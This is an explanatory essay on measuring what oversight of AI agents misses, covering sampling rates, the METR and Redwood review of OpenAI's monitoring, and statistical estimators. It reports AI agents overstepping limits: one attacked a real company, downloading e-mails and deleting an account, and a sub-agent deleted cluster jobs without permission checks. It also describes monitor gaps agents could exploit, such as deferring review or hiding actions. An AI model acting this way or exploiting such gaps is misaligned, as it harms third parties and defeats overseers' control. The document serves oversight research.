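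### Deciding before the session starts

Engineers who follow requests through large web services often use head-based sampling. The first program to receive a request decides immediately, usually by a random draw, whether to keep the trace, and passes that decision to every other program that handles the request. The traces it keeps are complete, and the rest add almost no overhead. Passing on the decision would matter for agents that start sub-agents, because if a main agent and its sub-agent each had an independent 10% draw, both traces would be kept only 1% of the time.

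Head-based sampling can't favour serious cases, because at the time of the decision nothing serious has happened. With a single rate r for all sessions,

P(kept, if harmful) = P(kept, if harmless) = r

A company can sample sessions at a higher rate if they look risky from the start, such as those with access to a production database, but it can't take account of what the agent will do later. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 spent more than 1,800 actions attacking the fictional target in its instructions. At about action 1,816, it came across a real company with almost the same name. Within 100 actions, it had downloaded users' e-mail addresses and deleted an account. A company choosing sessions at the start could not have distinguished this run from a harmless run of the same exercise. A system that selects sessions after they end can use what the agent did, but it has to record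 every session.

On a busy website, choosing requests to review at random seldom matters much, because a fault that affects one request usually affects thousands, and some of those end up in the sample. But an AI agent may delete a customer's database only once, and a random sample of sessions may not include the one where it happened.

Overseers also can't go back and review a trace that the system never stored. Anthropic could search its old evaluations because it had kept the transcripts and sampled only when choosing which to review. If it had stored only a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, there would have been a 53% chance that it had no transcript of any of the six harmful runs.

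### The 0.2% rate in Anthropic's August report

The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to rud.is, all the incidents behind the change occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. If so, this would be an unusually clear real case of sparse sampling hiding serious harm. The sampling rate is well supported, but its connection to the incidents is doubtful.

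thezvi reproduces a condensed version of the report's passage on monitoring, and its rates are the same as in April. The monitor that receives both prompts and outputs, by then running on Claude Opus 4.8, still sampled 0.2% of internal tool-using traffic other than the coding-agent calls that it sampled at 25%. Both figures are shares of calls, not of sessions.

An output's total chance of review may be higher than 0.2%. The outputs-only monitor samples 5% of outputs that contain extended reasoning and signs of tool use. If an output qualified for both samples and the draws were independent, at least one monitor would review it 5.2% of the time. There would then be an even chance that at least one output is reviewed after about 13 such outputs, instead of 347.

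An outside review by the evaluation organisation METR could not independently check the sampling rates. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

rud.is doesn't explain how it matched the incidents to the 0.2% sample, and Anthropic gives a different account. The UK institute's incident took place in the institute's own testing, where it had deliberately given the model internet access. The incidents that Anthropic found itself happened in evaluations built by an outside partner, Irregular, and left open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged at the end of August that its work on monitoring internal agents had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It didn't say how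 large a sample of evaluation transcripts it had reviewed. The likeliest explanation is that these runs lay outside the scheme to which the 0.2% belongs.

Even if rud.is is right, sampling alone wouldn't explain why nobody noticed. The Mythos 5 run had 1,881 actions. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the monitor would have received about four on average, with a 97.7% chance of receiving at least one. But it flagged only about 1% of the run's actions in Anthropic's later test, so the chance of its both receiving and flagging at least one would have been roughly 4%.

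For the Opus 4.7 run, sparse sampling would have been a bigger obstacle. The attack on the real company lasted about 150 actions, so there was a 26% chance that the monitor would have received any of them. The monitor flagged about half of the attack's actions when tested, so the chance of a flag would have been about 14%. A flag would still have had to pass the second-stage filter. thezvi reports that this filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185 but discarded most of the true positives in two cases.

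Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. It found signs of trouble on the first day and had identified three incidents by the end of the second. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions.

After the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The search found the same four incidents, spanning seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity. A random selection of 9.2 million transcripts would have had an 87% chance of missing all seven runs. Selecting transcripts by content worked far better, but it depends on knowing what to look for.

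thezvi would like every output to have at least some small chance of review, however harmless it seems. Anthropic's 0.02% sample of all traffic is a step in that direction, but the company says that its coverage is inconsistent.

The sub-agent that deleted the cluster jobs wasn't logged, so no sampling rate, however high, would have exposed it. According to rud.is, Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from running without permission checks. At the time of the August report, Anthropic's offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

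## How to measure what monitoring misses

To find out how much a monitoring system misses, overseers need a second source of information about what the agents did. They can record everything for a short time, consult a log kept for another purpose, plant events of their own, or compare two monitors that each see part of the activity.

### Recording everything for a short time

The most direct method is to leave the usual monitoring running and also record every event for a limited period. An analyst then counts how many events in the complete log also appear in the usual records. For the agents that produce 1,000 events a day, snapshots taken every minute would catch about 85 of the events in a day's complete log. Because the log also gives each event's duration, the analyst could calculate a catch rate for each length of event. These rates are more useful than the overall 8.5%, which would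 change if the agents ran a different mix of commands.

Recording for a shorter period takes fewer resources but reveals little about rare events. One hour would contain about 42 events, and about two times in three it would include no ten-minute event. Multiplying the hour's count by 24 would usually give a daily total within about 300 of the true one, if activity is steady through the day. But if 18 of the day's events are harmful, there is a 46% chance that none of them falls in the recorded hour. The choice of hour also matters because agents may do quite different work on a Sunday night and a Monday morning, so 24 randomly chosen hours spread over a month are a better guide than one complete day.

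Even a log treated as complete can have gaps. The logger can drop records when a machine is busy. If an agent runs outside the logger's coverage and exits before the next snapshot, it will be missing from both records, so the analyst won't count it as missed.

### Checking against an independent record

An independent record of agents' activity often exists already. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so a customer's bill gives a count of its agents' use that doesn't depend on its own monitoring. If a month's bill covers 500 million tokens and the stored traces add up to 450 million, at least a tenth of the use is missing from the traces. A firewall's log also records the time and destination of each outgoing connection. If it lists 400 connections from the agents' machines and the traces account for 380, someone can investigate the other 20 individually.

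A count of tokens for each employee would probably have shown that somebody at Anthropic was running sub-agents without monitoring, but not that one of them was deleting jobs. An agent can delete a local file with very few tokens and no network connection, so bills and firewall logs don't help much in finding brief, destructive commands. The billed and monitored totals can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as the bill including failed requests that the software repeated.

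This kind of comparison gives only a lower bound on how much monitoring misses, because some events are missing from both records. The true amount can be much higher. In the study of short-lived internet domains, the certificate logs contained only 30% of the Dutch domains that the daily snapshots had missed.

The two records also have to be able to fail separately. If the firewall log and the traces sit on the same server, a full disk or an agent with permission to delete files there can destroy both.

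### The METR and Redwood exercise at OpenAI

Outsiders can rarely check a company's coverage figure, because they don't know the total amount of activity. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each placed one person inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two could read the company's code, its internal documentation and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They mainly wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and to find out whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and METR published a short account on 22 October.

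The most detailed summary of the results is Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). METR estimated that 75% to 94% of one class of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. This class consisted of requests that agents running on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 made through the Responses API, a standard interface to OpenAI's models. Even with access to the code, the researchers could only estimate that about 6% to 25% of this traffic lay outside the monitoring system.

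METR estimated coverage at 99.2% for internal Codex agents, which write code, leaving 0.8% uncovered. In March, OpenAI had put the share of coding traffic outside its coverage at less than 0.1%, according to IT Brief UK, so METR's figure is at least eight times as large. Neither figure is alarming by itself, and the two describe different months and may not use the same definition of coverage.

"Eligible" is a weaker word than "monitored". It means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor, and some of it didn't. The monitor skipped the points at which agents compacted long sessions. METR estimated that this left around 10% of the eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. Together the two estimates suggest that a monitor received about 89% of Codex traffic:

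0.992 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89

The 10% figure is very uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data that METR needed to calculate it. OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem before the exercise and fixed it while the researchers were there.

Each of these percentages is a share of only some of what OpenAI's agents did. According to Bot Mutiny, METR left out agents on an internal research service because it couldn't tell how large the service was. The monitoring didn't cover reinforcement learning when the exercise began, though METR was told that OpenAI had monitored some training runs between March and June.

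Coverage also depended on when the monitor ran. The monitor examined an agent's work only when the agent handed control back to its user (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). An agent that kept working could therefore put off its review indefinitely. The researchers didn't have the access they needed to check whether any agent had done so.

METR also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that an agent could in principle have used to hide actions from the monitor, make it fail or get around restrictions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that one would have concealed hundreds of recent actions. For an agent trying to avoid detection, a coverage figure is therefore only an upper limit on what the monitor sees. More reassuringly, the monitor apparently failed on fewer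 than 0.2% of requests, and with a few minor exceptions it received everything the agent had seen.

OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards and greatly widened the system's intended coverage. Neither METR nor Redwood has checked these claims. OpenAI also said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards as it expanded the system, in a statement carried by The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

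Because the researchers had inside access, their estimate is better evidence than a figure a company reports about itself, but readers can't check how they arrived at it. OpenAI had the right to remove anything it considered confidential from the published account, and METR couldn't independently describe what was removed, though it endorses every finding it published. The estimate also applies only to the system up to and including 21 July, so it may be a poor guide to OpenAI's coverage today.

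According to the summary in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, the researchers advised monitoring agents every few minutes or messages rather than only when they finish, confirming that the monitoring takes place, and retesting the system from time to time.

### Planting events

Overseers can check that monitoring is taking place by running a harmless program many times and counting how often it appears in the records. Suppose the program runs for exactly two seconds and they start it at 300 random moments. With a snapshot every minute, it should appear about ten times, and anything from four to 16 would be unremarkable. If it never appears, the system is almost certainly broken, because a working one would miss all 300 runs in only about one in 26,000 tests. Repeating the test with programs that run for 30 seconds and ten minutes gives a catch rate for each duration.

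A handful of planted events isn't enough to measure a monitor's catch rate. If overseers plant 20 and the monitor catches none, its true catch rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

Severity is harder to imitate than duration. Testers don't want to cause real damage, such as deleting a customer database, so they use decoys or synthetic attacks, which are transcripts of harmful sessions that never took place. Anthropic's monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, with a statistical margin of only about four percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for differences between synthetic and real attacks. An attack invented by a person, or by a model following a person's instructions, may be more obvious than one that a capable model devises itself. Replaying real incidents through the monitor, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity runs, avoids this problem, but there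 are very few to replay.

It also matters where testers insert the attack. If they hand a finished transcript straight to the monitoring model, they learn only whether the model recognises the attack, not whether the company would have captured and stored the session or whether a person would have read it.

A 2026 winter fellowship project at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, concluded that outsiders can't judge how effective offline monitoring is overall at Anthropic or OpenAI. These were the only two developers identified in the project as having published anything about their offline monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person reads it, as happened with the two mass deletions of cluster jobs.

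The project recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review
- the share of those transcripts that the reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It adds that the synthetic attacks should resemble real ones, since otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

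The first three figures can be multiplied together to estimate how often somebody would act on a real attack. Suppose a company monitors 85% of its agents' outputs, its pipeline sends half of the synthetic attacks to a person, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they receive:

0.85 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.34

About 34% of attacks would lead to a response, if attacks are as common in unmonitored traffic as elsewhere. An attacker who can choose where to act would draw a response less often. If the company's monitor flagged 91% of synthetic attacks and its filters then discarded nearly half of them, the company could still truthfully announce the 91% figure. The delay needs its own figure because a response three months after an attack counts toward the 34% just as one after 30 minutes does.

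### Estimating the unseen total from two monitors

Planted events measure a monitor's catch rate for the kinds of event that testers thought of. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many real events nobody saw. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later take a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

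For two monitors, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of events that each one sees and m the number that both see. The estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose overseers add a second, independent schedule of snapshots to the system with 1,000 events a day. Each schedule records about 85 events, and about 33.5 of them appear in both. The estimated total is 85²/33.5, or about 216. That is less than a quarter of the true number and not far above the roughly 136.5 distinct events that the two schedules recorded.

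| Duration of event | True number | Seen by each schedule | Seen by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 900 | 30 | 1 | 900 |
| 30 seconds | 90 | 45 | 22.5 | 90 |
| 600 seconds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All, treated as one group | 1,000 | 85 | 33.5 | 216 |

The pooled estimate is so low because some events are much easier to catch than others. The method assumes that the second schedule catches the same share of all events as of the events the first schedule caught. But the first schedule caught mostly long events, which the second also catches easily, so the second finds 39% of the first schedule's events and only 8.5% of all events. The method therefore divides the second schedule's 85 events by 0.39 instead of 0.085, which accounts for the whole error.

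In general, if p is an event's chance of being caught by one schedule, and both schedules have the same chance of catching it, the estimate comes out at about

N × E[p]² / E[p²]

where E means the average over all events. The average of the squares is larger than the square of the average unless every event has the same p, so unequal catchability always pushes this estimate down. In the example, E[p]² is 0.0072 and E[p²] is 0.0335.

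Estimating the number of events separately for each duration removes the problem, because events of the same duration are equally easy to catch. The three estimates in the table add up to exactly 1,000. But snapshots alone can't distinguish 2-second events from 30-second ones, so the durations have to come from another source.

Even with the durations, the estimate for the short events depends on an average overlap of one event a day. On 37% of days there would be no overlap, and the formula would divide by zero. Another 26% of days would have two or more shared events, giving an estimate of around 450 or lower. Over a hundred similar days, the overlap would total about 100 events, and the typical error would be about 10%.

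The schedules also have to be independent, and regular schedules often aren't. If both take a snapshot every 60 seconds, with the second always 30 seconds after the first, no two-second or 30-second event can appear in both. Only the ten long events do, and the pooled estimate jumps to about 723. If both take snapshots at exactly the same moments, they record the same 85 events, and the estimate is 85. The figures in the table hold only if the schedules drift relative to each other, for example with intervals of 60 and 61 seconds.

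The second monitor works better if it is equally likely to catch any event. Suppose a logger records every event and the overseers examine a random tenth of its entries. They would see 100 events, of which the snapshots would have caught 8.5 on average, and the estimate would be 85 × 100 / 8.5, or 1,000. Only one of the two monitors has to be free of length bias, and the overseers don't need to know how long any event lasted.

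Every version of the method leaves out events that one of the monitors could never have seen. For example, if a team's agents are connected to neither monitor, their events add nothing to n₁, n₂ or m, no matter how many there are.

### Why agreement with employees proves little

The same arithmetic applies to monitors that read traces and decide which ones look harmful. Suppose there are 100 harmful sessions, 40 blatant and 60 subtle, and each of two monitoring models catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each model flags 42 sessions, and if their errors are independent within each group, they share 33. The estimated total is then about 53, and the models have found 51 between them. The overseers would conclude that they had caught nearly everything, when they had missed 49 sessions. They can't fix this by estimating blatant and subtle sessions separately, because nobody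 knows how many subtle sessions went unflagged or what they look like.

OpenAI has offered a comparison of this kind as evidence for its monitor, reporting that the monitor flagged every session that employees had independently reported. This result may overstate the monitor's sensitivity, the share of harmful sessions it flags, because employees mostly report what they happen to notice, and they are more likely to notice obvious misbehaviour.

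Suppose 100 sessions contain misbehaviour and employees report the ten most obvious. The monitor flags all ten, plus 20 of the other 90, so it catches everything employees reported but its sensitivity is only 30%. Capture-recapture wouldn't reveal the problem. Employees found ten sessions, the monitor found 30, and ten were found by both, so the method would estimate a total of 30, the same number the monitor flagged.

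If the employees' reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, perfect agreement would be stronger evidence, but ten reports would still be too few. A monitor with 74% sensitivity would catch all ten about one time in 20.

The monitor also found cases that employees had missed. That is a good reason to run it, but it doesn't show how much the monitor itself misses. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic without more targeted tests, including deliberate attempts to defeat it.

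On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

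Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The claim about internal use depends on coverage and sensitivity. If OpenAI's safeguards would detect each attempt 34% of the time, as in the invented company above, five independent attempts would all go undetected about 13% of the time. An empty list of incidents is therefore much stronger evidence if Apollo can establish how much of the internal use was monitored and how many planted attempts the monitor catches.

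Apollo plans to publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. In the summer exercise, METR had no comparable right to describe what OpenAI had removed.

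## How sampled records can be reweighted

If overseers know how likely each event is to enter their records, they can estimate the total number of events from the ones they saw. A snapshot every minute catches one in 30 of the two-second events, so each two-second event in the records can count as 30. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting because each recorded event is weighted by one divided by its probability of being recorded.

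### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

Suppose a system produces N events, and event i has inclusion probability πᵢ. Overseers want the total of some quantity y over all N events. If y is 1 for every event, the total is the number of events. If y is an event's duration, the total is the time that all the events took up, and if y is 1 for harmful events and 0 for the rest, the total is the number of harmful events. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed this estimate of the total:

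Ŷ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the observed events

To see that it is right on average, let Iᵢ be 1 if the records include event i and 0 if they don't, so that the average of Iᵢ is πᵢ. Then, summing over all N events,

Ŷ = Σ yᵢIᵢ / πᵢ

E[Ŷ] = Σ yᵢE[Iᵢ] / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ

The last sum is the true total, so the estimate is unbiased. For the system with 1,000 events a day and a snapshot every minute, the weights are as follows.

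| Duration of event | Distinct events seen | Inclusion probability | Weight | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 | 1/30 | 30 | 900 |
| 30 seconds | 45 | 1/2 | 2 | 90 |
| 600 seconds | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 85 | | | 1,000 |

Adding up durations with the same weights gives 10,500 seconds of activity, so the estimated average duration is 10.5 seconds. This is correct, whereas the unweighted average of the 85 events is about 87 seconds. The weights also correct the harmful share. If 18 of the two-second events are harmful each day, snapshots catch about 60 harmful events in a hundred days. With weights, these represent 1,800 events out of 100,000, so the estimate rises from 0.7% to the true 1.8%.

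The same method works for reviews of stored traces. Suppose a company samples 25% of its coding agents' tool calls and 0.2% of its other tool-using traffic, the rates that Anthropic reported for one of its monitors. The monitor flags 50 of the sampled coding calls and two of the others. Each flagged coding call stands for four calls and each of the others for 500, so the monitor would be expected to flag about 200 coding calls and 1,000 others if it checked all the traffic, even though coding accounts for 50 of the 52 flags in the sample.

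Weights can also correct a sample of single actions that over-represents long sessions. In the earlier example, each action had a 1% chance of selection, and the sample included 86 short sessions of ten actions and 87 long sessions of 200. Weighting the short sessions by about 10.5 and the long ones by about 1.15 recovers the original counts of 900 and 100. To calculate these weights, overseers need to know how many actions each sampled session contained.

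### Undoing length bias

A list of sightings, in which a ten-minute event appears ten times, needs different weights. An event of duration d produces d/T sightings on average, so each sighting should count as T/d events. The 100 sightings of ten-minute events then count as a tenth of an event each, or ten events in total. Giving each of them a weight of one, as in the table, would make the estimated total 1,090. *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014) covers both kinds of list by defining π as the expected number of times an item enters the sample.

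To recover the distribution of durations, the analyst doesn't even need to know the sampling interval. The density of durations among sightings is g(d) = d·f(d)/E[D], where f is the true density. Rearranging gives

f(d) = E[D] · g(d) / d

so f(d) is proportional to g(d)/d. Because f has to add up to one over all durations, the true mean must be

E[D] = 1 / E_g[1/D]

where E_g is the average over sightings. This is the harmonic mean of the sighted durations: the number of sightings divided by the sum of one over each duration. For the 175 sightings in the example,

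175 / (30/2 + 45/30 + 100/600) = 175 / 16.67 = 10.5 seconds

The ordinary mean of the same 175 durations is 351 seconds. The harmonic mean works only for sightings. It gives about 5.1 seconds for the 85 distinct events, because an event longer than a minute is no more likely to be on that list than a one-minute event.

*Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimation with length-biased data* (Borrajo, González-Manteiga and Martínez-Miranda, 2016) credits this estimate of the mean to the statistician D. R. Cox, who published *Some Sampling Problems in Technology* in 1969. The classic example is a sample of the textile fibres that cross a given point in a yarn.

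Vardi (1982), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Presence of Length Bias*, worked out how to combine a length-biased sample with an ordinary one. Overseers have both if they keep a complete log for an hour and also take snapshots all day. With m events in the log and n sightings, the method gives each observed duration d the weight

1 / (m + n·d/E[D])

The denominator is proportional to the expected number of times an event of that duration appears in the two samples combined. E[D] is unknown, so a computer searches for the value that makes the weights add up to one. In the example, the hour's log would contain about 42 events. Adding it to the snapshots would raise the number of two-second observations from 30 to about 68 and hardly change the number of ten-minute ones, so the log adds data where the snapshots have the least.

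A later paper by Vardi, *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, extends the approach to any number of samples with known selection rules. One such rule is min(1, d/T), the chance that a distinct event appears in a snapshot.

Ignoring length bias can badly distort estimates from real data. In *Nonparametric Estimation Under Length-Biased Sampling and Type I Censoring*, Jacobo de Uña-Álvarez (2004) analysed the unemployment spells of 1,009 married women in Galicia, in north-west Spain. All of them were out of work when surveyed, so longer spells were more likely to be sampled. A standard analysis that ignored this bias severely overestimated the share of spells that last beyond any given length.

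The survey followed each woman for at most 18 months, and 563 of the spells were still going when it stopped. The method gives these unfinished spells no weight and compensates by giving more weight to long completed spells. The chance of catching a spell is proportional to its duration d. Once caught, it ends within a follow-up period τ with probability min(1, τ/d). The chance that a spell is both caught and completed is therefore proportional to min(d, τ), so each completed spell gets a weight proportional to 1/min(d, τ).

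Overseers could do the same with agents by following every process in a snapshot for the next minute. Only ten of the 100 sightings of ten-minute events would end during that minute. Adding 30 two-second events and 45 thirty-second ones gives the same 85 completed events as in the table, with the same weights.

### When only the elapsed time is known

If overseers can't follow every process to its end, they may know only how long each one had been running at the time of the snapshot. *A Comparison of Information Concerning the Regression Parameter* points out that such data have a second distortion in addition to length bias, because each process is observed at a random point before it ends.

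Both can still be undone. An event can show an elapsed time of a seconds only if it lasts longer than a, so elapsed times have the density

P(D > a) / E[D]

The number of sightings per second of elapsed time therefore falls in proportion to the share of events still running. The table shows this for the 175 sightings.

| Elapsed time | Sightings | Sightings per second | Compared with the first row |
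|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | 33.3 | 16.7 | 100% |
| 2 to 30 seconds | 46.7 | 1.67 | 10% |
| 30 to 600 seconds | 95 | 0.167 | 1% |

Exactly 10% of the events do last longer than two seconds, and 1% last longer than 30. The mean duration, E[D], can be estimated from the first row. The density at an elapsed time of zero is 1/E[D], so dividing the 175 sightings by 16.7 per second gives a mean of 10.5 seconds.

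Counts in a sample go up and down by chance, but the true density can never rise as elapsed time grows, so statisticians fit the best curve that never rises. *Nonparametric confidence intervals for monotone functions* (2014) does this with data from 618 women in France who were trying to become pregnant and reported how long they had been trying. Fertility researchers like this design because they don't have to follow couples for years. *The Use of Time to Pregnancy for Estimating and Monitoring Human Fecundity* cites an American study in which infertility rates estimated this way were consistent with those from studies that did follow couples. This is encouraging, but a survey is much more likely to catch people trying to conceive than periodic monitoring is to catch a command that runs for milliseconds.

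Doubling the average elapsed time gives the length-biased mean duration, not the true mean, because a random sighting falls on average halfway through an event. In the example, doubling turns 175 seconds into 351. *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies* compares doubling with another quick method, which divides one year by the share of people who started within the past year. Doubling gives twice the true mean when the standard deviation of the durations equals their mean. The second method is more accurate, but it is especially sensitive to surveys that miss newcomers.

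The equivalent for agents is the share of sightings with less than one second elapsed. In the example, this share is 9.5%, which again gives 10.5 seconds. If the snapshots missed half of the processes that were in their first second, the estimate would be about 20 seconds.

### How far off one estimate can be

Being right on average is not the same as being right on a given day. If the records catch or miss each event independently of the others, the variance of the estimate is

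Var(Ŷ) = Σ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ, summed over all N events

For the number of events in the example, this comes to

900 × 29 + 90 × 1 + 10 × 0 = 26,190

and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 162. On roughly 95% of days the estimate will lie between 680 and 1,320. The unweighted count has a standard deviation of only about seven, but it varies around 85 instead of 1,000. Reweighting replaces a consistent error with a random one, which shrinks as data accumulate. Averaged over a hundred days, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 16.

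The variance formula includes the events that nobody saw, so overseers have to estimate it too. *Bootstrap inference for the finite population total under complex sampling designs* (2019) gives the usual method, which is to divide by πᵢ a second time and add up only the observed events:

Σ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ²

This is also right on average, but it tends to be too small on days when the estimated total is too low. If the snapshots happen to catch 20 two-second events instead of 30, the estimated total is about 700 and its estimated standard deviation is 132. The overseers would then report too narrow a range.

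The variance depends heavily on whether snapshots catch events independently. Suppose an agent starts its two-second commands in batches of ten, all at the same instant, so that a snapshot catches either the whole batch or none of it. The estimate still averages 1,000, because its average depends only on each event's own inclusion probability, but its standard deviation rises from 162 to about 511. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* gives the general variance formula, which also requires the probability that each pair of events appears together.

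A sample can be good for one purpose and poor for another because, according to the chapter, an estimate varies least when the inclusion probabilities are proportional to the quantity being added up. The chance that snapshots catch an event rises in proportion to its duration, up to the sampling interval, so they suit totals of time better than counts. In the example, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 4% of the total for time and 16% for the number of events.

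### Combining automated scores with careful reviews

A monitoring model can score every session or action, while people can examine only a few closely. Measuring the model's error rates once is not enough to correct all its later counts if those rates depend on what the agents are doing. Suppose the model catches 80% of harmful sessions in tests on short tasks, but only 40% on one team's long tasks. If that team has 100 harmful sessions, the model flags 40, and correcting the count by dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate of only 50.

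*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies the equivalent problem for models that judge whether agents completed their tasks. In an earlier analysis that the paper cites but did not rerun, three automated judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of sessions, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. In simulations with four agents, a single correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, even with perfectly measured average error rates.

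The alternative is to review a random sample of the sessions in question. Let mᵢ be a prediction for session i based on its automated score, and yᵢ the reviewer's finding. The estimated total is

Σ mᵢ over all sessions + Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ) / πᵢ over reviewed sessions

The second sum is the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the total prediction error. Adding it cancels that error on average, however poor the predictions are, as long as a session's own review doesn't influence its prediction.

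Suppose agents complete 10,000 sessions, of which 360 are harmful. The monitor flags 400 sessions, including 320 of the harmful ones. Reviewers open half of the flagged sessions and 5% of the rest, 680 in total. On average they find 40 false alarms among the 200 flagged sessions they open, and two harmful sessions among the 480 others. With a prediction of one for each flagged session and zero for the rest, the estimate is

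400 − 40 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 360

If the overseers relied on the monitor alone, they would report 400 harmful sessions. If they took the reviewed sessions as typical, they would estimate that 24% of all sessions were harmful (162 of 680), when the true share is 3.6%. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that either mistake can persist with more data. Even unlimited automated scores can favour the wrong system, and an average of selectively reviewed cases can stay biased however many cases people review.

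The scores also make the estimate more precise. If reviewers opened 680 sessions at random and the overseers ignored the monitor, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 70. Using the monitor's verdicts as predictions lowers it to 41, and reviewing flagged sessions more heavily lowers it to 29.

A bad monitor can make the estimate less precise. If it flagged half of all sessions at random, the estimate based on random reviews would remain unbiased but have a standard deviation of about 260. Ameur and colleagues avoid this by learning the predictions from reviewed cases instead of assuming the automated verdicts are correct. With a useless monitor, every session would then have a predicted chance of harm of about 3.6%, and the overseers would lose almost no precision.

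The review rate should be highest where the outcome is most uncertain. For a session with a predicted chance of harm m, the most efficient rate is proportional to √(m(1 − m)). With 680 reviews, the reviewers in the example should open about 35% of the flagged sessions and 5.6% of the others. They would still spend most of their time on sessions the monitor had cleared, since there are 24 times as many of these as flagged sessions.

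In a test on customer support tickets, Ao and colleagues' method picked the best system in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human reviews by about 90%. Picking the best system is easier in one respect than measuring harm, because reviewing can stop once one system is clearly ahead.

### Looking at the results more than once

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the analyst looks once, on a date chosen beforehand. Overseers of agents tend to look every week or after every review, and to stop when the result seems clear. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss. If they plan exactly 12 looks, they can keep the total chance of a miss to at most 5% by dividing it equally among the looks, which makes each interval about 46% wider, but this method doesn't work if the number of looks has no limit.

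A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the truth. Ameur and colleagues construct theirs from imaginary bets. For every candidate value θ of the success rate, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that θ is wrong. After each session, the gambler works out

W = m − θ + (y − m) / π

leaving out the last term if nobody reviewed the session. Half of the dollar backs a success rate above θ, and each session multiplies it by 1 + λW, where λ is the stake. The other half backs a lower rate and grows by 1 − λW.

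If θ is the true rate, W averages zero and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The confidence sequence leaves out any θ against which the gambler holds at least 20 dollars, so it has at least a 95% chance of always including the true rate, no matter how often anyone looks or why they stop.

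To keep the gambler out of debt, λ must be smaller than the lowest review rate, because one reviewed session can change W by as much as one divided by that rate. If the lowest rate is 5%, λ must stay below 0.05. Reducing that rate to 0.2% lowers the limit to 0.002, and the intervals then narrow much more slowly.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of agent sessions and recalculated the intervals after every session, up to 3,000 sessions per stream. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the streams, while the confidence sequence did so in 99.5%. In exchange for this guarantee, the confidence sequence's intervals were wider on average after the last session. The guarantee assumes that the true rate stays the same, as it would for an unchanged agent working on randomly drawn tasks. If a company updates the agent halfway through the month, the overseers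 need to restart the confidence sequence.

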